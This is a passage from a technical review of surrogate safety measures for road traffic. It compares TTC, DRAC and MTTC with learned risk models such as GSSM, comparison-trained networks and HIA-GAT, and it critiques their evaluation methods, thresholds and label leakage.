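| 15 m | 8.3% | 8 |
| 12.5 m | 4.0% | 17 |
| 10 m | 1.4% | 49 |
| 5 m | 0.02% | about 4,000 |

The last row is the tailgating case from the first section, which TTC and DRAC miss. The learned measure rates the gap as extreme because its inputs include both vehicles' speeds, not just the difference between them.

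That rating depends on how other drivers behave. If the spread were 1.0 instead of 0.5 because many drivers tailgate, the intensity of the 5 m gap would fall from about 4,000 to 19, although the follower would be in just as much danger. The rating also depends on the lognormal shape far in the tail, where there are few data. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li et al.) criticises crash estimates from extreme value theory for relying on tail assumptions that are hard to verify, and the same objection applies here.

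### Training without crash labels

Training needs only recordings of ordinary traffic. For each pair of vehicles, the network produces μ and σ, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the gap that the drivers actually kept more probable. Apart from terms that the network cannot influence, this amounts to minimising the average of

ln σ + (ln s − μ)²/(2σ²).

The second part penalises a prediction far from the actual gap, and the first stops the network from avoiding that penalty by always predicting a very wide spread. Nobody has to label dangerous moments, so every uneventful journey provides training data. The 2024 version used a Gaussian process trained on drone footage of lane changes on German motorways (the highD data set), whereas GSSM uses a neural network and several data sets.

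The drawback is that the model learns what is unusual, which is not always dangerous. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that a rare configuration can be safe and a common one hazardous. A habit that most drivers share, such as following too closely in rush-hour traffic, becomes part of the norm the model uses to assess risk.

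An intensity of 17 or more corresponds to the smallest 4 percent of gaps for the situation, so a well-fitted model will flag some moments in any traffic, however safe. Jiao and colleagues applied that limit and a TTC limit of 4.2 s to 13,364 lane changes on the German motorways. At least one measure flagged 713 of them for a second or more, and these contained 750 conflicts with another vehicle. Both measures identified 67 of the conflicts, TTC alone identified 18, and the learned measure alone identified 665. Jiao and colleagues present this as evidence that their measure covers more kinds of conflict. That may be right, since ordinary TTC has no value unless the projected paths cross, but without crash or near-crash records for those roads, the 665 could equally be unusual and harmless.

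### TTC and DRAC as special cases

The 2024 paper treats existing indicators as simplified versions of the same idea. Each measures how close the vehicles are and accounts for one fact about the situation, which is the closing speed for TTC and the square of the closing speed for DRAC.

The lognormal formula makes the connection exact. Suppose that the network learned that the typical gap grows in proportion to closing speed, so that μ = ln Δv + c for some constant c, with a constant spread. Then

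(ln D − μ)/σ = (ln(D/Δv) − c)/σ = (ln TTC − c)/σ

and the risk score depends on TTC alone. If the typical gap instead grew with the square of the closing speed, μ would be 2 ln Δv + c. Since D/Δv² equals 1/(2·DRAC), the score would then depend on DRAC alone.

MTTC also fits when the follower is accelerating relative to the leader. A threshold of T seconds on MTTC is then equivalent to a threshold of Δv·T + ½Δa·T² on the gap. A model can reproduce this threshold only if its inputs include the accelerations, and those of the basic GSSM do not.

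Jiao and colleagues conclude that a measure learned from the same information should be at least as good at indicating conflicts as a formula chosen in advance. Their argument shows that the model can represent TTC, but training may not find the best measure of danger, because it rewards the model for predicting ordinary gaps.

### Precision and recall

Researchers compare such measures by turning each into a warning system with a threshold and counting its successes and errors. Recall is the share of dangerous events that trigger a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that concern dangerous events. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

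Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, show why recall and precision are both needed. They sorted 85 rear-end conflicts from the 100-car study by how the drivers had braked, classing 28 as high risk and 57 as lower risk. They then set each indicator's threshold to catch all 28 high-risk events with as few false alarms as possible. At that threshold TTC had a recall of 100 percent, but it also gave a warning in 50 of the 57 lower-risk events, so its precision was 28/78, or 36 percent. Warning in every event would have given the same recall and a precision of 33 percent. DRAC did slightly worse than TTC, with 52 false alarms.

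A single threshold can make a measure look better or worse than it is, so researchers often plot precision against recall for every threshold and report the area under the curve. An area of one means that some threshold catches every dangerous event with no false alarms. Random guessing gives an area equal to the proportion of dangerous cases in the test, so areas from tests with different proportions are not comparable.

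The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases that trigger a warning. A system that misses one dangerous event in three is of little use in a car, so some tests use only the part of the ROC curve where recall exceeds 90 percent. The normalised area of that part is the share of safe cases that trigger no warning, averaged over recall levels from 90 to 100 percent. Random guessing scores 0.05.

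### Thresholds fitted to the 100-car events

Lu and colleagues arrived at thresholds of 4.5 s for TTC and 0.35 m/s² for DRAC. Their DRAC formula omits the factor of 2, so their DRAC threshold equals 0.175 m/s² on the standard scale, about a twentieth of the usual limit of 3.35 m/s².

Much of this came from one event, in which two vehicles were travelling fast at nearly the same speed. This is the tailgating blind spot again, and DRAC could detect the danger only with a very low threshold. Because the researchers required every high-risk event to trigger a warning, they had to use that low threshold for all the other events too.

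Lu and colleagues also added errors to the measured relative speed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed on average by only 0.019 for TTC and 0.016 for DRAC. These small changes are weak evidence that the indicators tolerate sensor error, because errors are unlikely to change the output much when a system already warns in 78 of 85 events. That system's F1 score was 0.53, compared with 0.50 for one that always warned.

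Jiao and colleagues applied a different criterion to recordings from the same source. They reconstructed vehicle movements in 180 of the 828 crashes and near-crashes, then kept 66 near-crashes with at least six seconds of data, no hard braking in the first three seconds, and both vehicles moving. A warning in the three seconds before the vehicles came closest counted as correct, and one in the first three seconds counted as a false alarm. For each measure, they chose the threshold that came closest to perfect recall and zero false alarms.

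| Measure | Fitted threshold | Near-crashes with a warning (of 66) | False alarms (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned measure | intensity of 17 | 63 | 3 |
| TTC | 4.2 s | 62 | 0 |
| DRAC | 0.45 m/s² | 61 | 5 |
| Proportion of stopping distance | 0.52 | 38 | 17 |

The last measure divides the gap by the distance the follower needs to stop at 5.5 m/s², without regard to the leader's speed.

TTC came closest to a perfect result by the paper's own criterion, but its lead over the learned measure could be chance because there were so few events. TTC's observed false-alarm rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of 4 percent. The result does not support the claim that the learned measure is better, but the test favored TTC. In 64 of the 66 near-crashes the other vehicle was ahead or behind, and the learned measure was learned from German lane changes filmed more than 15 years after the American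 recordings. A learned measure that loses so little on such different data has probably picked up something general about driving.

Both fitted TTC thresholds are close to van der Horst's comfort limit of 4 s and far from the Swedish 1.5 s, partly because the Swedish limit identifies encounters that are already severe, while a warning has to come earlier. A DRAC of 0.45 m/s² is the braking a follower needs when closing at 6 m/s from 40 m away, and a passenger would barely feel it. Neither study tested its thresholds on crashes or near-crashes other than those used to fit them.

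Precision will also be lower on the road than in such tests. The learned measure gave 63 correct warnings and 3 false ones, a precision of 95 percent, but the test contained as many dangerous periods as safe ones. If only one three-second period in 1,000 were dangerous, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce about 48 false warnings for every correct one, a precision of 2 percent.

### The SHRP2 results

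The SHRP2 events provide a harder and much larger test. This test used the two-dimensional form of TTC, which projects both vehicles forward at constant velocity and can handle merging and turning.

| | GSSM | Two-dimensional TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Normalised ROC area at recall above 90% | 0.729 | 0.139 |
| Median warning time | 2.60 s | 2.83 s |

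The improvement appears moderate in the first row and very large in the second. At recall levels above 90 percent, GSSM falsely warned in 27 percent of safe cases on average, compared with 86 percent for TTC.

TTC probably fails at high recall because the formula gives no value in some dangerous events. If the projected paths never cross in 15 percent of dangerous events, no finite TTC threshold can raise recall above 85 percent, and catching the rest would require warning all the time. The area under a precision–recall curve hides this failure because most of it comes from lower recall levels, where TTC works well.

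TTC warned slightly earlier, by 0.23 s. An automated system that starts braking 0.35 s after a warning, the delay in UN Regulation 157, and brakes at 6 m/s² can slow by 13.5 m/s in 2.60 s, and by another 1.4 m/s with the extra 0.23 s. A driver who takes 0.92 s to react and brakes at the same rate can slow by 10 m/s in 2.60 s. Both measures therefore leave useful time to act. Jiao and colleagues report that GSSM consistently beat existing measures on accuracy and timeliness in rear-end, merging and turning encounters, but the median warning times do not support the claim that it was timelier than TTC.

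### Acceleration, weather and motion history

The scores above are for the basic version of GSSM, whose inputs describe a single instant. Jiao and colleagues also trained versions with added inputs, such as acceleration, weather and the vehicles' recent motion, and found further gains. The inputs that most influenced rising risk were the direction of the other vehicle, the condition of the road surface, and the motion over the previous second.

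The last of these bears on MTTC, which improves on TTC by including acceleration. Speeds over a whole second are a more reliable sign of braking than a single noisy acceleration reading. They also show whether the braking has just begun or is about to end, which MTTC ignores because it assumes constant acceleration. The result therefore suggests that MTTC adds the right kind of information, but it does not test the MTTC formula.

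Including the follower's own acceleration can also lower a risk score. In one near-crash from the 100-car study, a vehicle merged in front of the instrumented car, which had to brake. DRAC gave a warning, but TTC never fell below 10.59 s, and the learned measure from 2024 stayed low as well. Jiao and colleagues explain that the car's braking counted as successful prevention of the conflict in their measure. Braking likewise gives the follower a longer MTTC or none. An automated vehicle could therefore underestimate the danger, because the score may fall as soon as the car starts to brake, while the danger passes only if it keeps braking.

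Road surface also affects the risk score through drivers' habits. If people leave longer gaps in the wet, a given gap becomes more unusual there and its risk score rises. But the learned correction is only as large as the one drivers make, so if drivers underestimate how slippery a road is, the model's correction would be too small.

### Limits of the SHRP2 evidence

Only 4 percent of the events were crashes, so the overall scores mostly reflect how well the measures recognise near-crashes. A measure might be good at detecting near-crashes, where somebody reacted in time, but not crashes, where nobody did. With only 110 crashes, a recall of 90 percent on the crashes would also have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

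The recordings relied on a forward-facing radar, which does not detect vehicles behind the car or most of those beside it. They therefore provide little information about crashes in which another driver rear-ends the instrumented car, which can also happen to automated vehicles that brake unexpectedly.

A third weakness is how Jiao and colleagues identified the other party to each conflict. When several road users were nearby, the study chose the dangerous one by a vote among the methods under test, which makes the test partly circular. If most methods pick the wrong vehicle, a method that correctly rates that vehicle as safe scores lower, and one that shares the error scores higher. It is hard to tell which methods benefited, but human judgement of the video would have been a more independent standard.

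### Learning from comparisons

Li and colleagues also train a network on driving data, but with some information about danger. They argue that nobody can say whether the risk at a given moment is 3 or 5 percent, but that it is often clear which of two moments is more dangerous. Their method builds such pairs from three sources:

- In a recording that ends in a crash or near-crash, a later moment is riskier than an earlier one.
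- A moment from such a recording is riskier than a moment from an uneventful one.
- A moment becomes riskier if one changes a single quantity for the worse, for example by shortening the gap or raising the closing speed.

The network gives each moment a risk score R. It sets the probability that moment a is riskier than moment b to 1/(1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))), so a moment that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88 percent probability of being the riskier one. Training raises the probability of the orderings given in the training pairs. Another term in the loss pulls the scores of moments around an impact toward a fixed high value, because comparisons alone leave the scale undetermined.

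Its inputs are the same 13 numbers that the basic GSSM uses, 12 that describe the situation plus the gap itself. Li and colleagues trained the network on 180 sequences with a conflict and 129 without, all from the 100-car events. They tested it on held-out events from the same study and then on SHRP2 crashes, which were not used in training. They compared it with GSSM, two-dimensional TTC, time advantage and the Emergency Index. Time advantage measures the margin by which two road users miss each other at a shared point on their paths, and the Emergency Index measures how much evasive action a vehicle needs.

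| Measure | 100-car: ROC area at recall above 90% | 100-car: mean warning time | SHRP2 crashes: ROC area at recall above 90% | SHRP2 crashes: mean warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.801 | 3.29 s | 0.520 | 1.83 s |
| Time advantage | 0.840 | 2.94 s | 0.442 | 0.75 s |
| Emergency Index | 0.839 | 3.45 s | 0.450 | 2.09 s |
| GSSM | 0.828 | 3.49 s | 0.765 | 2.63 s |
| Trained on comparisons | 0.971 | 4.32 s | 0.859 | 5.96 s |

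The warning times are the longest that each measure achieved with a precision of at least 90 percent.

On the 100-car events, GSSM did no better than the three formulas, two of which slightly beat it. On the SHRP2 crashes, the formulas did much worse than GSSM. Two-dimensional TTC has a precision of zero at 80 percent recall there, presumably because no threshold reached that recall. The formulas probably did worse on SHRP2 because the encounters differ. About nine in ten of the 100-car sequences involve a vehicle directly ahead or behind, for which constant-speed formulas work well. Li and colleagues attribute the formulas' results to the change of data set, but the formulas have no training to transfer, and the ROC area does not depend on the choice of threshold.

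The network trained on comparisons has the best ROC area in both tests, but its warning times need to be read more cautiously. The second kind of pair treats every moment of a conflict recording as riskier than any moment of a safe one, even before the danger arose, which rewards the network for recognising the kind of traffic in which conflicts happen. Each 100-car conflict sequence starts at least 4.5 s before the critical moment, so an average warning time of 4.32 s means that many warnings came close to the start of the sequence. The safe sequences also exclude any braking above 1.5 m/s², which makes them easier to distinguish from conflicts than ordinary traffic would be. A warning six seconds before a crash is useful if it is specific to that crash, but a system that warned throughout every busy stretch of road would also score well on this measure.

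At 90 percent recall on the SHRP2 crashes, GSSM and the new network have nearly the same precision (93.70 and 93.65 percent). Knowing which events ended badly therefore improved the ranking at the highest recall levels but did not improve every result.

### Indicators or raw motion?

These tests raise a practical question for anyone who trains a risk model: whether to give it the indicators or the measurements from which they come. For two vehicles closing in one lane, the choice matters less than it seems. TTC and DRAC together determine the closing speed and the gap, because

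Δv = 2·TTC·DRAC and D = 2·TTC²·DRAC.

With MTTC as well, one can recover the relative acceleration. In such encounters the three indicators contain the same information as the relative motion, so a network that receives them lacks only what the formulas leave out, such as each vehicle's speed and size and the state of the road.

When the vehicles are not closing, TTC is undefined and DRAC is zero whatever the gap, so the gap cannot be recovered from them. A network with only these two inputs therefore cannot learn that tailgating without closing is dangerous, however much data it has, but a network given the raw motion can.

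The results of Li and colleagues point in the same direction, but they also show that indicators can do well in combination. Instead of training a network on the 13 measurements, Li and colleagues combined time advantage, the Emergency Index and GSSM in a weighted sum with only nine learned numbers. On the 100-car events, the weighted sum had a ROC area of 0.965 at recall above 90 percent, against 0.971 for the network, and warned 3.58 s ahead instead of 4.32 s. None of the three measures exceeded 0.840 alone, so they evidently fail in different encounters. However, GSSM is itself a network trained on raw motion, and Li and colleagues report no result for the combination on SHRP2 crashes, where the formulas had failed.

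Fine-tuning GSSM on pairs of moments raised its ROC area only from 0.828 to 0.832. A measure based on where the gap falls in a distribution apparently can't learn to rank danger very differently.

Formulas also supply knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn from scarce events. Li and colleagues tested the value of this knowledge by training a network only on the third kind of pair, which encodes the rule that shorter gaps and higher closing speeds are more dangerous. The ROC area improved quickly with little data but then stalled at about 0.61, compared with 0.91 for training on pairs from the moments before real conflicts, because knowing the direction of each quantity's effect is not enough to weigh one quantity against another. Training only on pairs from a traffic simulator gave an area of about 0.20, but when real events were few, adding simulated pairs raised the area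 from 0.71 to 0.84.

A better formula might also narrow the gap. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) criticises TTC for reducing collision avoidance to one dimension. It defines risk as the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. This measure has no parameters to tune and was developed with five open data sets and more than 600 real crashes.

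The definition changes the ranking of the two encounters from the first section. A follower closing at 20 m/s from 50 m needs to brake at 4.0 m/s², but if both cars are 2 m wide and the next lane is free, it can instead move 2 m sideways in the 2.5 s available, which takes only 0.64 m/s². For the follower closing at 4 m/s from 6 m, braking at 1.3 m/s² is still easier than moving sideways. The short gap is the more dangerous encounter by this measure, as it is by TTC but not by DRAC. If the next lane is occupied, the follower can't escape sideways, and a measure computed for one pair of vehicles at a time doesn't account for that.

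A developer can predict the formulas' failures from their assumptions, and so can add a headway rule for tailgating before the car goes on the road. The failures of a learned measure depend on its training traffic and may appear only in use. Li and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of the inputs from that of the model, because the weighted sum and the network differ in both. A cleaner test would train the same network once on the indicators and once on the raw motion, then compare the two versions on crashes from a study not used to train either.

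## A gradient-boosted model that forecasts conflicts from TTC, MTTC and DRAC

Conflict indicators can also serve as the labels that a model learns to predict. *Driving Safety Prediction and Safe Route Mapping Using In-vehicle and Roadside Data* (Huang, Jafari and Jin, 2022) describes an early example that used all three. Its model forecasts whether TTC, MTTC or DRAC will cross its usual threshold within the next one or two seconds, with an accuracy of 97 to 99.9 percent. Much of that accuracy may come from simple arithmetic, because the inputs included the indicator's present value, and the future value follows from it if nobody changes speed.

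### How the model works

Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence. Each tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap is below 12 m, and gives every case in the same final group the same score. The model adds up a case's scores from all the trees. If the total is F, the predicted probability of a conflict is 1/(1 + e^(−F)).

The training procedure fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Suppose that 16 percent of the training cases are conflicts, and that the model starts by giving every case a probability of 0.16. The error is then 0.84 for each conflict and −0.16 for each safe case. The procedure chooses questions for the first tree that separate the two groups, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the scores. It then fits the next tree to the new, smaller errors. Huang and colleagues used LightGBM, a fast version of this method.

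The trees in a gradient-boosted model normally split on one input at a time, so an indicator such as TTC can help them. On a graph of gap against closing speed, a TTC of 1.5 s is a slanted line. A tree that has only those two inputs needs many splits to approximate that line, while a tree that has TTC as an input needs one.

Huang and colleagues trained six models, one for each combination of indicator and forecast period. A conflict meant a TTC or MTTC below 1.5 s or a DRAC above 3.35 m/s², limits they took from common practice. The inputs fall into six groups:

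- **Driver behaviour:** where the driver is looking, how far the eyes and mouth are open, a score for the effect of the driver's emotion on driving, and whether the driver counts as average or aggressive.
- **Road:** whether the lane goes straight, turns, merges or diverges.
- **Vehicle status:** whether the vehicle is in a queue, its direction, and the angle to the vehicle ahead.
- **Distance:** the distance to the vehicle ahead and a safe following distance for that type of driver.
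- **Speed:** the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and the difference in speed from the vehicle ahead.
- **The indicator itself:** its present value and its value over the previous second.

A phone on the dashboard captures the driver's facial data. For vehicles without a phone, Huang and colleagues trained a simplified model whose only driver input is a label of average or aggressive, which a roadside camera can supply. A driver counts as aggressive after exceeding the speed limit by 8 mph, accelerating at more than 5 m/s² or braking at more than 3 m/s².

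### Forty minutes at one intersection

A camera on a garage roof above an intersection in New Brunswick, New Jersey, recorded the road data over 40 minutes on an afternoon in May 2021, at 20 frames a second. Huang and colleagues trained the models on the first 20 minutes and tested them on the rest. Of the 1,833 trajectories, 36 belonged to four recruited drivers who repeatedly drove through the intersection with the phone running.

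At least one of the three indicators signalled a conflict in 16.2 percent of the training data. Huang and colleagues balanced the classes by adding artificial conflicts interpolated between similar real ones. They also tested the method in a driving simulator, where 52 volunteers drove for 20 minutes on each of three maps and were free to tailgate, speed or answer the phone.

| Accuracy (%) | TTC, 1 s | TTC, 2 s | MTTC, 1 s | MTTC, 2 s | DRAC, 1 s | DRAC, 2 s |
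|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, no driver inputs | 99.0 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| Road, with driver inputs | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Road, with driver inputs but no artificial conflicts | 97.8 | 97.9 | 96.1 | 93.7 | 94.4 | 92.8 |
| Simulator | 99.5 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

A program that always predicted "no conflict" would have been right at least 83.8 percent of the time on the training traffic, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that the models can forecast conflicts. However, precision and recall were also at least 96.9 percent on the road with driver inputs. The driver inputs improved every forecast, but they came from only four people, who were probably in both the training and test periods, so the gain may not carry over to other drivers.

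The TTC labels may also miss some conflicts. Huang and colleagues record each vehicle's position at its front bumper, and their printed formula uses the distance between the two front bumpers as the gap. (The formula also reverses the speed difference, probably a misprint, since every closing pair would then have a negative TTC.) When a follower touches a leader 4.5 m long, their front bumpers are still 4.5 m apart. If the software used the printed distance, TTC could fall below 1.5 s before contact only at closing speeds above 3 m/s, and a slower rear-end collision would not have counted as a conflict.

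The study's purpose was to make a live risk map for drivers and road authorities. A set of rules combines the three forecasts with a road segment's yearly crash count to give a score from 0 to 100, and each segment takes the score of its riskiest vehicle. Predictions of the risk level two seconds ahead were right in 85.5 percent of cases. All 9,829 cases with a "very small" risk were predicted correctly, compared with 65 percent of the other 6,786. The model predicted too low a level in 302 of the 682 cases in which the risk turned out to be "large". Small error rates for single vehicles can therefore lead to much larger error rates for a map.

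### When the label is a threshold on the input

At constant speeds, TTC falls by one second every second. The rule "TTC is now below 2.5 s" therefore forecasts a crossing of 1.5 s one second ahead, and the same rule with 3.5 s works for two seconds. If both accelerations are constant, the same rules hold for MTTC. DRAC takes one more step. After h seconds at constant speeds, its value is

DRAC/(1 − h/TTC).

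For example, a follower closing at 10 m/s from 24 m away has a TTC of 2.4 s and a DRAC of 2.1 m/s². One second later, the gap is 14 m and DRAC is 3.6 m/s², over the limit. These rules need no training, and the model's inputs contain every quantity they use.

Removing TTC from the inputs would not solve the problem, because the distance and the speed difference together determine it. Huang and colleagues found that these two were among the most important inputs, as would be expected if the model had learned to calculate TTC from them.

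Similar problems occur in other fields. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes how leakage, which gives a model information it should not have, leads to exaggerated claims about performance. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), for example, a first harmful event of "animal" in a crash report already identifies a wildlife collision, so a model that receives this field can be almost perfectly accurate without having learned anything.

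The forecasting model is a milder case. A car has its present TTC when it makes the forecast, so the model can properly use it as an input. But its score is hard to interpret, because an accuracy of 99 percent could mean that the model anticipates what drivers will do or that it has learned to subtract one second from the present TTC. Huang and colleagues compared versions with and without driver inputs and artificial conflicts but did not compare their models with a constant-speed rule, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

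Simple rules can be hard to beat. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) found that assuming a constant velocity predicted pedestrians' paths better than the leading neural networks of the time. For vehicles, *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) gives reproducible results for such simple methods on the Next Generation Simulation recordings. The rules should do best over short periods. *HERMES* cites a finding that TTC performs worse when the forecast extends beyond about two seconds, the longest period that Huang and colleagues used.

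### What a model must show to have learned more

The constant-speed rule is wrong when a vehicle changes speed. If the follower in the example above brakes at 3 m/s², its TTC after one second is 2.2 s instead of 1.4 s, so the forecast is a false alarm. The rule also misses conflicts. In the first section's worked example, TTC is still 5.0 s when the leader starts to brake, but it falls to 1.0 s two seconds later. MTTC drops to 2.9 s as soon as the leader brakes, so it would have given a warning.

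Neither formula can forecast braking that has not yet begun. In the earlier tailgating example, TTC is undefined until the leader brakes, then drops to 1.4 s within half a second. A learned model could estimate the probability of this drop in advance, since very short gaps should precede threshold crossings more often than long ones. A model trained on labels that describe the future can therefore learn that tailgating is dangerous even when TTC is undefined.

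*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) examined 745,540 readings of one vehicle following another on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51.2 percent of them the follower was no faster than its leader, so the constant-speed rule never forecasts a conflict. Laughter instead calculates how close the vehicles would come if the leader braked now and the follower kept its present acceleration until it reacted. With braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, 7.6 percent of the readings in which the follower was no faster would lead to a collision. That share depends on the assumed braking, but a separate simulation with the gap and the braking held fixed also produced more collisions when the follower was accelerating harder.

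A fair test would compare the model with extrapolation at constant speed and at constant acceleration, with all methods set to the same false-alarm rate. It would count only encounters that had not yet crossed the threshold, and report separately those in which a driver changed speed during the forecast. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) makes part of this comparison on 200 episodes that ended in a collision. Its model, which estimates the driver's cognitive limits as it runs, gave a warning at least half a second before the collision in 89.5 percent of them, compared with 41.5 percent for a version without the cognitive part and 22.0 percent for a constant-velocity rule. This margin suggests that the model does more than extrapolate, but these figures do not measure how often each method gives a false alarm.

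### HIA-GAT: labels from the same frame

More recent work still makes its labels from indicators. *HIA-GAT* (Malazizi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph attention network to classify single frames of freeway traffic as risky or not, using the Next Generation Simulation recordings of two Californian freeways, I-80 and US-101. Each vehicle in a frame is a node, linked to other vehicles within 100 feet (30 m) in the same or a neighbouring lane.

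A frame counts as risky if the indicator for any pair of vehicles is below a threshold. For vehicles in one lane the indicator is TTC, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 s. For lane changes it is post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one vehicle leaving a stretch of road and another entering it, with thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 s. To measure PET, the program divides each lane into cells 5 feet long. Once a vehicle has stayed in its new lane for a second, the program finds the shortest interval since another vehicle occupied the same cells. Three more sets of labels combine the two indicators.

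These labels mix the risks of many vehicles. The average frame contains about 150 vehicles, and on I-80 more than half of the frames have at least one pair with a TTC below 1.5 s. Such a frame may not be dangerous for a given driver.

The TTC task is also more circular than the one in the 2022 study, because the label describes the same frame as the inputs. The inputs include every vehicle's position, speed, lane and length, so the TTC formula would reproduce the labels almost exactly and achieve an area under the ROC curve (AUC) close to one without any training. The table gives the average AUC for the network and three of the seven methods that Malazizi and colleagues compared it with. Random forest and XGBoost are tree-based models that receive only summary statistics for the frame, such as the highest closing speed. GraphSAGE is a simpler graph network.

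| Labels | Freeway | Random forest | XGBoost | GraphSAGE | HIA-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | I-80 | 0.901 | 0.898 | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| TTC | US-101 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.844 | 0.858 |
| PET | I-80 | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| PET | US-101 | 0.745 | 0.719 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| All nine sets | I-80 | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.801 | 0.835 |
| All nine sets | US-101 | 0.858 | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.867 |

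HIA-GAT has the highest average on both freeways, but it is the best method in only one of the 18 comparisons. The paper's claim that it performs best in seven of nine comparisons on each freeway is true only against HomoGAT, a graph network that handles both kinds of link in one stream. On TTC labels, the tree-based models clearly perform best, and all the methods perform worse than the formula.

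The PET results are more informative because PET depends on when an earlier vehicle left the space. A single frame does not record this, so the network has to infer that time from the current arrangement of vehicles. The graph networks with access to neighbouring vehicles did this much better than the tree-based models. Malazizi and colleagues reasonably conclude that summary statistics lose the relationship between the two vehicles in a lane change. However, one input, a flag for vehicles that changed lane within the past second, reveals part of the answer.

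The network also estimates, for each vehicle, whether the danger comes from its own lane or from a lane change. Malazizi and colleagues report that this estimate favors the correct source more than 99 percent of the time when the labels use only one indicator. But in those cases every conflict in the training data is of the same type, so always giving the same answer would also be right. With labels that combine indicators, the accuracy was as low as 18 percent for one group of vehicles.

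Malazizi and colleagues split the data randomly, which may have raised all the scores. The recordings contain ten frames a second, so a test frame probably has near-copies in the training set. To avoid this problem, *HERMES* kept each video segment within a single fold when tuning its tree-based models. However, its labels are partly circular, because they combine TTC with distance, and distance and relative speed are among the inputs.

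### More inputs, more sensitivity

Obtaining the labels separately from the inputs can reduce circularity. For *A New Modelling Approach for Predicting Vehicle-based Safety Threats*, Formosa, Quddus and colleagues drove an instrumented car on the M1 motorway in England for about 19 hours. They calculated the indicators from the car's radar but identified conflicts from video, by looking for evasive actions and for vehicles that came close in time or space, and then checked the conflicts by hand. They separated the two because labels that depended on the inputs would have biased the results. The separation is incomplete, since the video criteria also include time, distance and speed, but a radar error no longer appears in both the input and the label.

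Twelve neural networks with different inputs were trained to predict conflicts 0.2 s ahead. Some received indicators calculated with "looming", a method that checks whether another vehicle is on a collision course with any corner of the car. An object takes up a wider angle of view as it approaches. The method combines the change in that angle with the object's bearing and the car's rate of turn, and so can include vehicles still in the next lane.

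| Inputs | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity with looming | False-alarm rate with looming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC only | 28.9% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 6.4% |
| TTC, MTTC and PET | 26.2% | 3.4% | 38.3% | 4.7% |
| Three braking indicators, including DRAC | 39.2% | 4.4% | 49.8% | 4.8% |
| All six indicators | 47.5% | 9.3% | 54.7% | 6.9% |
| All six, with traffic, weather and the car's own motion | 81.6% | 9.8% | 86.8% | 10.6% |

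Looming raised sensitivity (recall) in every pair, but it reduced false alarms in two pairs and increased them in three. The paper's abstract says that looming gives a low false-alarm rate, which is fair for most rows, though the most sensitive model has the highest rate in the table, at 10.6 percent. Because conflicts made up only 6.6 percent of the readings, about 64 percent of that model's warnings were false. A program that always predicted "safe" would have been right 93.4 percent of the time, more often than any of the 12 networks.

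The biggest gain came from adding traffic, weather and the car's own motion, none of which describes the other vehicle. The gain may be real, because dense or uneven traffic produces more conflicts. But Formosa and colleagues split their readings at random between training and testing, and the data came from only 15 trips at 15 readings a second. Temperature, wind and traffic flow change slowly, so the network could have used them together to recognise the time of a particular conflict without learning what caused it. Testing the network on whole trips left out of training would settle this. The study also did not test a network with the extra inputs but without the indicators, so it is unclear how much the indicators contribute to the best result.

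### What an early warning is worth

The best argument for these models is that a driver with enough time to brake can avoid a crash without knowing its probability. A driver who takes 0.92 s to react and is closing at 10 m/s must brake at 8.6 m/s² if warned when TTC reaches 1.5 s, but at only 3.2 m/s² if warned one second earlier. The earlier warning can therefore prevent a crash, even though the 1.5 s threshold may be a poor measure of risk.

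This defence justifies early warning in general, but a higher TTC limit also gives earlier warnings. A learned model has to give the same notice with fewer false alarms, or more notice with the same number. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) reports an average warning time of 2.8 s for its learned system, against 2.1 s for an improved TTC rule. That difference favours the learned system only if both give about the same number of false alarms.

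The defence also does not apply when the forecasts are used to estimate crash risk, as in a risk map. Even perfect forecasts of a TTC below 1.5 s would be only as closely related to crashes as that threshold is. Li and colleagues trained their network on comparisons between moments in real crashes and near-crashes. They make a similar objection to all methods based on surrogate measures, because these methods do not use collision outcomes directly to set their scores.

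Another problem is that the model learns how drivers usually respond. If drivers approaching a queue with a TTC of 2.4 s nearly always brake within the next second, an accurate model will learn to forecast no conflict. It will give fewer false alarms than the constant-speed rule, but it will also fail to warn a driver who is looking at a phone, unless its inputs reveal the distraction. The dashboard camera in the 2022 study could supply that information, but with only 36 trajectories the study offers little evidence that it would. The problem is greater for an automated vehicle, because the forecast assumes human braking, which the vehicle may not provide.

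## Three neural networks that take the indicators as inputs

A tree-based model takes an indicator as one more column of numbers, while a neural network gives its developers more choice about where the indicator enters and in what form. Three recent networks differ in these choices and in what they predict. One recognises conflicts at an intersection, another predicts when people will brake, and the third predicts how risky a ride in an automated car feels. None of them predicts crashes, and only the first was retrained without the indicator to see whether it helped.

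### HERMES: DRAC on the links between road users
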